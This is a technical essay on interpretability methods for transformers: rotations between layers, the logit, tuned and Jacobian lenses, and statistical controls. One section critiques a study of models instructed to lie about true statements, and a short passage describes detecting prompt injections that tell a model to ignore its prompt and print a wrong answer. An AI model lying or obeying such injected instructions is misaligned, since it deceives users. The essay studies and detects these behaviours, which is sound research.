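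However, a fitted rotation isn't necessarily noise just because its distance from the identity matches the value for a random rotation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) aligned independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. The distance matched the random value, √(2d), to within 0.1%, yet the rotations also worked for tools that weren't used in the fit. For example, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks states down into a dictionary of features, transferred from one copy to another with almost no loss after the states were rotated. Separate models share no coordinate system, so a random-looking rotation between them is plausible. For such a rotation to occur between adjacent layers of one model, the layer would have to add a vector about 1.4 times as long as the state.

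Compressing the states first reduces the number of tokens needed, but both layers must use the same axes. Otherwise, the fitted rotation will partly describe the difference between the two sets of axes. In *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) follow states through a series of subspaces, each fitted to a few neighbouring blocks. The axes within each subspace are arbitrary, so moving from one subspace to the next can add rotation that the network did not produce. To avoid this, they align neighbouring sets of axes before measuring any angles.

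More tokens won't help distinguish copying from rotation. Suppose all the variation at one layer is in the first half of the coordinates, so a state is (x, 0), and the block copies that content into the second half, giving (x, x). A 45-degree rotation with a 41% increase in length fits this perfectly. But the first half still holds x, so a later block that reads only those coordinates gets the same input as before. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to check whether the content is still present along its original directions at its original size.

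### From a shift to a nonlinear map

Rotation is one of several ways the later states might depend on the earlier ones. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) fit a series of increasingly flexible maps, each of which includes the one before as a special case. They compare states of the same inputs under two prompts, but the maps apply equally well to two layers. In the table, a and b are vectors, c is a single number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D scales each axis separately, M is any matrix and g is a small neural network.

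| Map | Formula | What a gain at this step means between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | The blocks add the same vector to every state |
| Rotation with one scale | b + c(x − a)Q | The content turns as a whole, or all of it grows or shrinks |
| Separate scale for each axis | b + (x − a)QD | The blocks strengthen some directions and weaken others |
| General linear map | b + (x − a)M | The blocks mix or merge directions |
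| Nonlinear map | b + g(x − a) | The write depends on the state in a way that no matrix can express |

Cheng and Kriegeskorte score each map by how much it reduces the error left when there is no map at all:

R²_k = (RSS_0 − RSS_k) / RSS_0

Here RSS_k is the squared error of map k on held-out inputs, and RSS_0 is the squared distance between the two sets of states. Between two layers, RSS_0 is the total squared length of the summed writes, so carry-over does not raise the score. For the three writes in the earlier table, which have no shared component, the gain at the rotation step would be 1 for the antisymmetric map, 0 for the random directions and about 0.5 for the fixed random matrix.

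When comparing layers, the rotation step needs to be split in two to separate changes in scale from rotation. The first step fits a scale factor alone, and the second also allows rotation. Without this split, a block that only doubles every state would produce a perfect fit at the rotation step even though it rotates nothing.

Gains on held-out data can be negative, because a more flexible map can fit the training tokens better but new tokens worse. In 768 dimensions, a rotation has 294,528 free parameters and a general matrix has about twice as many. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit the linear map with ridge regression, which penalises large matrix entries. Their nonlinear map is a network with one hidden layer, and they treat its gain as a lower bound on what nonlinear maps could explain.

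A large remainder after the last step may mean that attention brought in information from other tokens, rather than that the blocks computed a complicated function of the token's own state. No map from a single token's earlier state can predict that part of the write unless the state already contained the information.

In some comparisons, maps more flexible than a rotation give no useful improvement. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fits rotations between separately trained models of different languages. At layer 8, the nearest match to an English state after rotation was its French counterpart 98.1% of the time. Neither a general linear map nor a small neural network improved the matching. The remaining errors were spread over many minor directions.

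Cheng and Kriegeskorte got a different result for prompts. Shifts and rotations explained much of the change in the states, but it took a general linear map to approximate the arrangement of inputs that the second prompt produces. A map can therefore explain much of the variance while missing the structure that matters for the task.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router at each layer sends every token to a few of many small networks. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, kept only the part of each state that can affect the router's choice, and aligned these parts across all layers with rotations fitted on training text. In the Granite model, predicting that the aligned state would stay the same from one layer to the next gave a held-out R² of 0.38. One linear map shared by all layers raised this to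 0.54, and a separate map for each pair of layers raised it to 0.62. Random rotations did not produce the benefit of alignment, and shuffling the tokens removed almost all of it.

Labzin and colleagues prove that each router's coordinates are arbitrary, so this alignment is not evidence that the network rotates its states. Their comparison with ordinary residual states is more informative. Using the same number of dimensions for both, they predicted the main principal components of Granite's states at the next layer with an R² of 0.86, and the routing part with an R² of 0.54. But the routers depended more on the routing part, which recovered 99.9% of their choices, compared with 80% for the principal components.

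### Concepts that turn together in a 12-layer model

Oskin trained nine language models of GPT-2 Small's size on web text and analysed the five that trained successfully. Oskin fitted a rotation between each pair of adjacent layers using about 250,000 token states, enough to bring the fit expected by chance down to around 0.002, and then applied these rotations to the positions of a set of concepts not used in the fitting. The rotations explained 93% of the variance in the concepts' positions at the next layer. Leaving the positions unchanged (the identity map) explained 76%, so the rotations accounted for about 70% of the remaining variance.

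The concepts turned by about 29 degrees per layer. A single rotation for each transition kept 98–99% of the agreement when Oskin tested it on different inputs. As a control, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the procedure recovered it with an R² of 1.00.

An angle of 29 degrees is unremarkable by itself in such a shallow network. Gahtan and colleagues measured the average length of writes in Pythia-160M, which also has 12 layers, and random writes of that length would turn each state by about 33 degrees. Oskin's result is informative because the concepts move together, in a way that can be predicted from ordinary token states.

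To explain the turn, Oskin approximates each layer's write by a matrix A multiplied by the state. The layer then multiplies the state by I + A, which can be split into a rotation and a stretch. If A is symmetric and not too large, I + A only stretches the state, so the turn comes from A's antisymmetric part. This part accounted for 0.675 to 0.687 of A in the trained models, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix. Oskin calls these figures shares of energy, but they must be ratios of norms, because half of a random matrix's energy is antisymmetric. A trained layer is about as asymmetric as a random matrix, which suggests that the turn may be a by-product of how layers work rather than something that training specifically favours.

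The matrix A also depends on which states the analyst uses. Oskin replaced the real states with artificial Gaussian states that had the same mean and covariance. The antisymmetric part of A shrank by less than a fifth, but its direction changed by about 65 degrees. A rotation fitted on web text may therefore be wrong for other kinds of text, such as computer code, even if the rotation there is about as large.

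Oskin then asked whether the final answer comes from rotating earlier content. From layer 8 to layer 11, where the models form most of their predictions, the best rotation explained only 0.38 of the change, and 64% of the final state was new content. The states also became 1.74 times as long, which rotation alone can't do. Between layers 1 and 6, the best rotation explained 0.33 of the change, and 81% of the content was new. The rotation and new-content figures add up to more than 1 in both ranges, so they can't be shares of the same total.

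Oskin concludes that the models write their answers instead of rotating earlier content into place. The carry-over baseline supports this and suggests that rotation matters even less. If random writes made the states 1.74 times as long, the copied earlier state would account for 1/1.74², or 33%, of the later state's squared length, and 67% would be new. The measured values are close to these, although the comparison is rough because Oskin fitted the rotation to centred states. Most of the 0.38 could come from copying, with little or no rotation.

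Oskin also fitted a separate rotation to each of 44 common tokens, looking for tokens whose states rotate cleanly. The best candidates were function words and punctuation marks, and even for these the rotation explained 0.20 on average. Oskin says that the network doesn't perform rotation at any depth, which is too strong given the 29-degree turns in the same models. The results support the narrower claim that a rotation of the whole state doesn't produce the answer.

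Distance explains only part of the fall from 0.93 to 0.38, because if each layer kept 93% of the structure, three layers would keep about 80%. The two measurements also differ in scope, since the first tracks a set of concepts while the second tracks everything in each token's state, including what attention has just brought in from other tokens.

These results all come from one author and one small architecture trained on one collection of text. The results vary little between models (0.933 to 0.938 for the concept rotation), so random differences in the starting weights are not the main worry. We don't know whether concepts turn by a similar amount in larger and deeper models. In the 64-layer Qwen model that Gahtan and colleagues measured, a write of average length at right angles to the state would turn it by only about 10 degrees.

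### Following the direction of one concept

An analyst can follow a single distinction, such as true versus false statements, through the layers instead of fitting a rotation to all the states. A common way to find the distinction's direction is to subtract one group's average state from the other's, in this example the false statements' average from the true statements' average.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) similarly compares a concept's direction at the start and end of the range of layers in which the model assembles it, for 17 types of concept in 29 model architectures. The average cosine was 0.285, an angle of 73 degrees, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases. The paper describes this as rotation and concludes that a direction taken from too early a layer is still changing.

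A low cosine is good evidence that the best direction for detecting a concept changes with depth, but it doesn't show that the original direction has gone. The difference between the two groups' average states follows the same residual update as the states, so the later difference equals the earlier one plus the difference between the groups' average writes. If this addition is at right angles to the original difference and about 3.4 times as long, the cosine is 0.285 even though the original difference is fully intact.

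Projecting the later states onto the earlier direction can distinguish these cases. If the blocks only added a larger difference in other directions, the two groups would be as far apart along the earlier direction as before. If the difference turned by 73 degrees without growing, their separation along the earlier direction would fall to 28.5% of what it was.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, used Procrustes fits to recover such distinctions in an 8-layer model trained on logic problems. They gave the model vectors that marked each token's role, such as the conclusion of a rule. The cosine between the states and these role vectors fell with depth, but rotating the states back into the input space restored much of it. They infer that the layers rotate the content while keeping it accessible. Since a rotation also fits copied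 content, the restored cosine is better evidence that the content stays accessible than that the layers rotate it.

### Directions that separate between honest and lying prompts

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of rotation in *Representations in Motion*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether statements were true or false, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. At each layer, they found a direction separating true from false statements under each prompt and computed the cosine between the two directions. The cosine started near 1, began to fall around layer 9 and ended close to −1.

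Both directions in each comparison come from the same layer, so the comparisons don't test whether the basis changes between layers. They show that the model treats the two prompts more differently in deeper layers. The same pattern appeared when the task was to identify whether an object was on the left or the right from another person's point of view.

The pattern doesn't require anything to rotate. Let **a** be a difference between true and false statements that is the same under both prompts. Let **b** be a difference at right angles to it that reflects the answer the model is about to give, and which therefore changes sign when the model lies. The honest direction is **a** + **b** and the lying direction is **a** − **b**, and their cosine is

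(‖a‖² − ‖b‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

This cosine is 1 when **b** is absent, 0 when **a** and **b** are equal in length, and −0.8 when **b** is three times as long as **a**. If the skip connection carries **a** forward unchanged while later blocks make **b** longer, the directions will appear to diverge even though the model still represents which statements are true along the same direction.

Yang, Chan and colleagues measured the effect as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half. With 32 layers, this is the largest of 256 differences, so it will often be sizeable even without a real pattern. They therefore ran a permutation test, in which they shuffled the true and false labels within each prompt 10,000 times, recomputed the directions and recorded the largest drop each time.

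| Task | Average largest drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Another person's viewpoint | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 1.16 | 0.632 |
| Wrong answers from lack of knowledge | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The p-value is the chance of a drop at least this large with shuffled labels. The test supports the effect for lying and for the change of viewpoint. For agreeing with the user, shuffled labels produced a drop at least as large in most runs, so the drop of 1.16 is not evidence of the effect, although the main text presents this task as a second clear case. The fourth task was meant as a negative control with no rotation, but its drop was also significant. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the tasks that supposedly involve rotation from the control.

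The team also copied the average outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention component) from the lying runs into honest ones. Doing this for only a few heads, mostly from the middle layers, moved both the answers and the directions towards the lying pattern. Randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. Yang, Chan and colleagues rightly conclude that the behaviour and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation produces the lie.

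### Do layers rotate?

From the match between cosine and CKA curves, Jiang and colleagues inferred that representations hardly rotate between the layers of a vision transformer. Other work infers extensive rotation from the success of Procrustes fits or from the need for a tuned lens, which learns a separate map from each layer to the output. Much of the disagreement arises because these methods measure different things.

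Matching curves can rule out a large turn of the directions with most of the variance, but they barely register turns of directions with little variance. If a concept accounts for 1% of a state's squared length and moves entirely onto an unused direction at right angles to its old one, the cosine between the states before and after the move is still 0.99 and linear CKA doesn't change. But any later block that reads the old direction will no longer pick up the concept.

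High Procrustes scores are equally weak evidence that the basis changes between layers. Gahtan and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found near-perfect linear relationships between adjacent layers, with a Procrustes similarity above 0.99. But the identity map is both linear and a trivial rotation, so a layer that copied its input and added only a small update would also score highly. Evidence for a basis change depends on how much better the fitted map aligns the layers than the identity map does, which a high score alone doesn't show.

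| Result | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine and linear CKA both stay high | A large turn of the main directions | Turns of minor directions |
| A rotation beats the identity map on new text | Writes unrelated to the state | Copying onto new directions, or a turn that untrained weights would also produce |
| One concept has different directions at two layers | A single fixed direction that works best throughout | The old direction surviving beneath a larger new one |
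| Two prompts have opposite directions at one layer | The same treatment of both prompts | A shared part that the model carried forward unchanged |

The results of Jiang and colleagues and of Oskin can both be right. If the whole state rotated by 29 degrees at each layer, the cosine similarity between adjacent layers would drop to 0.87 while linear CKA stayed at 1, so comparing the two scores could reveal the rotation. If only a set of concepts that accounts for little of the variance rotated, the two scores would hardly differ. Running a held-out Procrustes fit on the same states, once on the full states and once on the concepts alone, would show which is happening.

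## Reading each layer in the output space

A Procrustes fit compares two layers directly. An analyst can instead convert every layer's states into the format of the model's output, a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and compare those probabilities. All layers then share one space whose axes have a known meaning. But the comparison covers only the information that the model's last step can extract from a state, and the more flexible of the two standard methods can make an early layer look as though it already contained the answer.

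### The logit lens

A language model's last step, the read-out, normalises the last state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token, to give each token v a score z_v. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(z_v) by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens.

The last state is h_l plus every later write, so in a network with L blocks the model's output is

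p = softmax(W_U Norm(h_l + S_l))

S_l = F_l(h_l) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

The logit lens sets S_l to zero:

q_l = softmax(W_U Norm(h_l))

The logit lens gives the output the model would produce for a token if block l and all the blocks after it were deleted. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the lens this way and credits it to the blogger nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that the readings from GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer.

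Some of that movement is guaranteed, because the lens ignores only what later layers write. No writes remain after the last layer, so the lens gives exactly the model's output there, and only a few remain after the layers just before it.

The lens works less well on other models. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers, the top token was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. A likely reason is that the skip connections carry the input token's vector forward, and the read-out may decode that vector back into the same token.

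Setting the later blocks' writes to zero is also arbitrary. If those blocks add the same vector to every state, the read-out will have adapted to that vector during training, so leaving it out shifts every reading in the same direction.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens replaces the missing writes with an estimate based on the state itself. Belrose and colleagues first add a constant vector b_l for each layer, which makes up for the average of the later writes. They then add a matrix A_l, which can move content from one direction to another:

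q_l = softmax(W_U Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

It helps to write A_l as I + B_l, where I is the identity matrix. The read-out then receives

h_l + (B_l h_l + b_l)

and the bracket stands exactly where S_l stood in the model's own formula. It is an estimate, linear in the state apart from a constant, of what the later blocks will write. Belrose and colleagues describe the map as a translation from one layer's basis into the basis of the final layer. The formula allows that, but it equally allows a forecast of results that the later blocks have yet to compute.

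To train the lens, they leave the model unchanged and choose A_l and b_l to minimise

E[KL(p ‖ q_l)], where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p_v log(p_v / q_v)

The average is over tokens of text, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so extracting information that never reaches the output doesn't reduce its loss.

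Each map starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million tokens. For a model as wide as GPT-2 Small, the map has about 590,000 adjustable numbers per layer. Learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer would require about 39 million per layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that this needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

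### A trajectory of distributions

Applying a lens at every layer gives a sequence of distributions for the same token, one per layer, which Belrose and colleagues call a prediction trajectory. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model has read A B C A B, and the token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rank first only at the end.

KL(p ‖ q_l) suits comparisons with the final output because it weights each token by the probability that the model finally gives it. It is not symmetric. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(p ‖ q) is 0.53 bits and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.74 bits. When two intermediate layers are compared, neither is the reference, so the analyst can average the two directions. The average can still become very large if one layer gives almost no probability to a token that the other gives high probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing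 each distribution with the mean of the two, and it never exceeds 1 bit.

A lens also doesn't remove carry-over, so neighbouring readings agree partly because neighbouring states do. If a write changes the token scores by small amounts, the KL between the readings before and after it is about half the variance of those changes, weighted by the current probabilities. Halving the write therefore cuts the KL to about a quarter, as it does the cosine's distance from 1. The shuffled-write baseline works here too, with the distance measured between lens readings.

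One way of comparing distributions does remove most of the carry-over. In Aitchison geometry, which Belrose and colleagues use for their causal tests, subtracting one distribution from another means subtracting their log probabilities. If we leave the normalisation out, the step between two logit-lens readings is

log q_(l+1) − log q_l = W_U F_l(h_l) + a constant

Subtracting one layer's read-out from the next layer's cancels the carried-over state and leaves only what the later layer added, mapped into the output space. With normalisation the cancellation is not exact, because the model divides the two states by different lengths. Belrose and colleagues weight the tokens by the model's final probabilities so that rare tokens, which number in the tens of thousands, do not dominate the result.

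### When states agree and outputs don't

Take a state with three coordinates and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "dog". The score for "cat" is 20 times the second coordinate, the score for "dog" is 20 times the third, and the first coordinate affects neither. The state is (10, 1.0, 0.9), which gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. The next block writes (0, 0, 0.3), and "dog" now has a probability of 0.98. (The normalisation would rescale both states by almost the same amount, so it is left out.)

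The cosine between the two states is 0.9996, and a random write of the same size would give the same value. An analyst who looked only at the states would conclude that the block had done nothing, even though it had reversed the prediction.

Now let the state be (1, 2, 1) and the write (10, 0, 0). The cosine falls to 0.58, but "cat" still scores twice as high as "dog", so the ranking is unchanged. The probabilities do change once the normalisation is included. The new state is 4.6 times as long, so the normalised scores are 4.6 times closer together. If "cat" had a probability of 0.89 before the write, it has 0.61 after it. A KL distance would detect this change, but a comparison of top tokens would not.

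In a real model, the vocabulary is much larger than the width of the state, so almost every direction in the state has some effect on the read-out's output. But the read-out gives some directions far less weight than others. A write along a low-weight direction may still matter a great deal, since a later block can read it and write the result along a direction with more weight.

Agreement between states therefore shows how much of the vector has stayed the same, while agreement between lens outputs shows whether the model would produce the same output if it stopped at either layer.

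Changes in the top token should also be reported with the probabilities. If the scores in the first example were equal to the coordinates instead of 20 times as large, the same write would still move "dog" into first place, but the probability of "cat" would only fall from 0.52 to 0.45, and the KL divergence between the two readings would be 0.016 bits.

### How the lenses perform in trained models

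Belrose and colleagues measured how far each lens systematically favours some tokens over others. They averaged the lens's distribution over a dataset, did the same for the model's output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means the lens gives tokens, on a weighted geometric average, a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them. By comparison, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

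GPT-Neo is a hard case because the logit lens was already known to fail on it. But the bias appeared even though the lens in this test kept the model's last block to help, and it shows that a trajectory of raw logit-lens readings can drift for reasons unrelated to the text. The tuned lens had much less bias. It also had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token, at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B.

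To find out why the logit lens fails, they compared the covariance matrices of different layers in Pythia 12B:

similarity = ⟨C_l, C_m⟩ / (‖C_l‖ ‖C_m‖)

The numerator of the similarity between two layers' covariance matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated the covariance after that. When Belrose and colleagues removed these dimensions, the similarity fell smoothly as layers got further apart. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer.

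They call the smooth fall in similarity representational drift and see it as a reason to give each layer its own change of basis. But the covariance doesn't depend on which input had which state, and it can drift without any content moving. If each block only wrote along its own new set of directions, the similarity would fall smoothly even though every earlier feature stayed in place. Linear CKA also falls smoothly in this case.

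A more direct test is to use one layer's lens on another layer. Belrose and colleagues define the transfer penalty as the increase in cross-entropy (the average next-token prediction loss, in bits or nats) when the lens trained on layer l is applied to layer m instead. Penalties in Pythia 12B were mostly low, especially between neighbouring layers, and their rank correlation with covariance similarity was −0.78. Some of that correlation is probably because both quantities depend on how far apart the layers are. Comparing only pairs of layers with the same separation would show how much remains.

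Lenses trained on layers with the outlier dimensions had a larger penalty on layers without them than lenses trained on layers without them had on layers with them. This may be because the lens learns to use the large values as part of its constant term, so its output shifts when they are missing.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed each one from the state and ran the rest of the model. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most influential directions with values from other inputs and compared the resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output.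 These changes were more similar at later layers, as they must be when fewer blocks remain, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens depends mainly on features that the model does not use.

The choice of lens can change a conclusion about depth. For each question, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer of Pythia 12B after which the top answer stopped changing and the training step at which the model's answer had settled. With the tuned lens, questions that settled late in training also tended to settle late in the network on all 11 tasks in their results, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two of the tasks. On one of these, which involves spotting duplicate questions, the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens.

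Reducing each state to a distribution can also discard useful information. Belrose and colleagues used whole trajectories to detect prompt injections, which in their tests were added instructions to ignore the rest of the prompt and print a wrong answer. Their method detected these perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but a simpler detector that used the states of one middle layer did at least as well on almost every task.

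### How a trained map can agree with the final layer too early

A tuned lens can match the final output even when the state doesn't contain the answer. Suppose an early state records only that the prompt asks for a colour, and later blocks work out which one. In the training text, the answer is red in 60% of such prompts, blue in 30% and green in 10%. The lens minimises its training loss by turning "asks for a colour" into these probabilities. Its top token, red, will then match the model's final answer in 60% of the prompts, before any block has worked out the colour. The logit lens would show no colour at this layer unless the read-out happened to respond to the direction that marks the question.

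In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report something very similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer "red" to one of their prompts, the model has to identify Mars, which the prompt doesn't name. The logit lens showed Mars and then red in the upper layers. The tuned lens ranked red first from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and Mars appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. On prompts involving a poem and a face drawn in text characters, the tuned lens mostly showed whitespace, because whitespace came next.

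They chose those prompts to illustrate the problem, but they also compared the lenses systematically on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. They counted how often each lens placed that concept among its top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k values. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens overall and recovered almost nothing on two of the sets. In those two, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token well had little chance of showing anything else.

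The third method in the comparison was their own, the Jacobian lens. It also uses a matrix for each layer, but doesn't train it to match the output:

J_l = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)], for t′ ≥ t

q_l = softmax(W_U Norm(J_l h_l))

Each entry of J_l measures how much a small change in one coordinate of the state at token t changes a coordinate of the final state at the same token or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these derivatives over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For the same token, the derivative is the identity matrix, which comes from the skip connections, plus the derivative of what later layers add to the state, and the logit lens keeps only the identity matrix.

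The Jacobian lens found the intermediate concepts most often on all six sets. Yet through most of the network, its distributions were further from the model's output than the logit lens's, and the tuned lens's were the closest at every depth. In this model, ranking the lenses by closeness to the final output almost reversed their ranking by how well they revealed intermediate steps. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction for that concept.

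The comparison comes from the team that designed the Jacobian lens, and it covers only single-token intermediate concepts. Still, the tuned lens result is what we would expect from its training loss. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a method that averages the states preceding a given word, and its readings sometimes jumped to the answer too early as well, though the problem was milder. The cause therefore seems to be fitting a map to predict the output, not the KL loss in particular.

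The tuned lens has a further weakness in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that its matrix there was close to the identity and that nearly all the difference from the logit lens came from the constant b_l. When they removed the constant, the KL divergence between the two lenses' outputs fell to nearly zero. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths. At the least, its advantage over the logit lens there does not come from information in the state about the particular text.

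A lens that gave the model's average output for every input would have zero bias, because its average output would equal the model's. Low bias therefore doesn't show that a lens has extracted any information from the activations. The perplexity results are better evidence. Belrose and colleagues found that perplexity tended to fall from each layer to the next, whereas a constant output would have the same perplexity at every layer.

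An early match with the final output could still mean that the model has already found the answer. But in the small models that Oskin analysed, late blocks added most of the answer as new content, so an early match in such a model would have to be a prediction of the answer.

### When a lens shows nothing

A lens's failure to show some content is weak evidence that the content is absent. One example comes from vision-language models, which turn patches of an image into vectors that a language model processes alongside the text. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) applied several lenses to these visual tokens in 15 models and used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the top five words described the patch or something related to it. The logit lens produced a suitable word for 24% of the visual tokens, and did particularly badly in early layers. Comparing the tokens' states with the model's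 input vectors for words gave 32%.

Their own method compares each state with the states of words in about three million image captions, taken from several layers of the same language model. It found a suitable word for 68% of the visual tokens. The judge agreed substantially with human annotators on 1,020 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). In early layers, the closest matches were often word states from the middle of the network, such as layers 8 to 16, so a read-out built for the last layer was a poor fit. Some of the gain may come from the captions, which contain many words for visible things. Scoring caption words drawn at random would show how much.

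*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) makes a stronger claim, based on function vectors. To make one, Nadaf takes the average state after 15 demonstrations of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and subtracts the average state for prompts without demonstrations. Adding this vector to a state often makes the model perform the task. Across 12 tasks and six models, this worked in 10 cases where the logit lens almost never had the right answer in its top ten at any layer. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% correct answers, while the lens reached at most 5.6%.

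That gap comes partly from how the experiment measures the two figures. The experiment applied the lens to runs without the function vector, and the lens's best reading for capitals came at layer 32, the end of the network, so the unsteered model was not about to give the answer anyway. A steered answer also counts as correct if it appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens has to show the answer's first token. When Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs of this model, it still reached only 7.8%, which is hard to reconcile with 88% correct answers unless the answer often came after the first generated token.

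Nadaf then tested whether a change of basis was hiding the answers by training a lens that multiplies each coordinate by its own factor and adds a constant. With this lens, 13 of 14 gaps remained (the count is higher here than in the main comparison). Nadaf concludes that differences in basis can't explain the gaps. But a diagonal map cannot rotate the activations. If the answer lies along the first coordinate and the read-out responds only to the second, rescaling the first has no effect on the read-out.

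Nadaf's lens was also trained on a different target, the squared distance to the final state, which favours the directions with the most variance whether or not they affect the output. The layers that needed the largest corrections tended to become less readable, with a correlation of −0.48 between correction size and improvement in readability. A tuned lens with a full matrix and the KL loss might do better.

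A small neural network trained to predict the answer from the state recovered it in 5 of the 10 cases. When the task was to give a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the network had the right answer in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 8% for both lenses. Nadaf takes this as evidence of non-linear encoding. However, the tests included a diagonal map and a non-linear network but not a full linear map, which might have recovered these answers too.

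The remaining part of the claim is an example of the second worked case. Adding a function vector to the state barely changes the read-out at that layer, but it leads the later blocks to produce a different answer.

### Controls for a trained lens

The simplest control is a **constant lens**, which returns the model's average output distribution for every input. Its expected KL from the model's output is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. If these entropies are 9 bits and 3 bits, the expected KL is 6 bits. A tuned lens that also has a KL of 6 bits at layer 3 does no better than a lens that ignores the text, even if the logit lens has a KL of 12 bits.

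**Restricted maps** extend this idea with a series of increasingly flexible lenses, from a constant alone to a full matrix, like the maps that Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted between states. If the lens improves at the step that first allows it to rotate the state, content has to move to other directions before the read-out can pick it up. However, even a rotation can make a forecast, because it can turn the direction for "asks for a colour" onto the direction for "red".

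**Shuffled targets** can expose forecasts if the analyst shuffles among prompts that call for the same kind of answer. A lens trained to match the outputs of randomly chosen other tokens can learn only the overall distribution, so with enough data it ends up close to the constant lens. Shuffling only among prompts that ask for a colour keeps the kind of answer but breaks the link to the particular one. In the earlier example, a lens trained this way would match the true outputs as well as the ordinary tuned lens does, at an average KL of 1.3 bits, which would show that the early state encoded only the kind of question.

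Nadaf's results include an example of this. On the task of naming an object's colour, the small neural network had the right answer in its top ten 82 to 88% of the time in all six models. These scores don't show that the states hold the colour, because the same network trained on shuffled labels scored 88 to 99% on those labels. There are so few colours that a network can score this high by always listing the common ones. Nadaf required the real score to beat the shuffled one by at least 5 percentage points, and so rejected all six results.

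The control matters most when there are few training examples. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models long strings of letters from random processes with hidden states. They then fitted linear maps from the models' activations to the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those hidden states. Each fit used 1,000 positions in a space of up to 4,096 dimensions, so a close match on those positions would be weak evidence, as with a Procrustes fit to too few tokens. On held-out positions, R² was as high as 0.99 for the real targets and close to zero for shuffled and random targets.

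The same experiment shows how much a lens depends on its training target. Balcells and colleagues trained tuned lenses to match the true probabilities of the next letter instead of the model's output. For most combinations of model and process, the lens came closer to those probabilities than the model's final output did. A reading from such a lens is evidence of what someone could extract from the state, which can be more than the model's output reflects. Distilling from the model's output, as Belrose and colleagues do, prevents this problem but does not prevent forecasting.

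Applying a lens trained on a late layer to an early layer helps to distinguish a forecast from an answer that is already there. Because the answer is present in the late layer, a lens trained there relies little on the direction that marks a question about colours. If this lens shows the right colour at the early layer, the answer is probably present there in its late form. If it shows no colour but the early layer's own lens does, the early layer's lens is either forecasting the answer or correcting for a change of basis.

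A pair of prompts can distinguish between the two explanations. The analyst changes one detail so that the correct colour becomes blue instead of red, then applies the early layer's lens to both prompts. If the lens outputs red for both, it is only giving the most likely colour. If the output changes to blue, the state at least contains information that determines the answer, although that may be the planet's name and not yet its colour.

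A low transfer penalty is less informative between neighbouring layers, because most of the later state is a copy of the earlier one. The analyst can set a baseline with shuffled writes, applying the layer-10 lens to each layer-10 state plus block 10's write from a different input. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 bits on the real layer-11 states and 0.30 bits with shuffled writes. The real writes then match the lens's format much more closely than carry-over and the general character of the writes would explain. If both penalties were 0.05 bits, the analyst would learn little from the successful transfer about what block 10 did.

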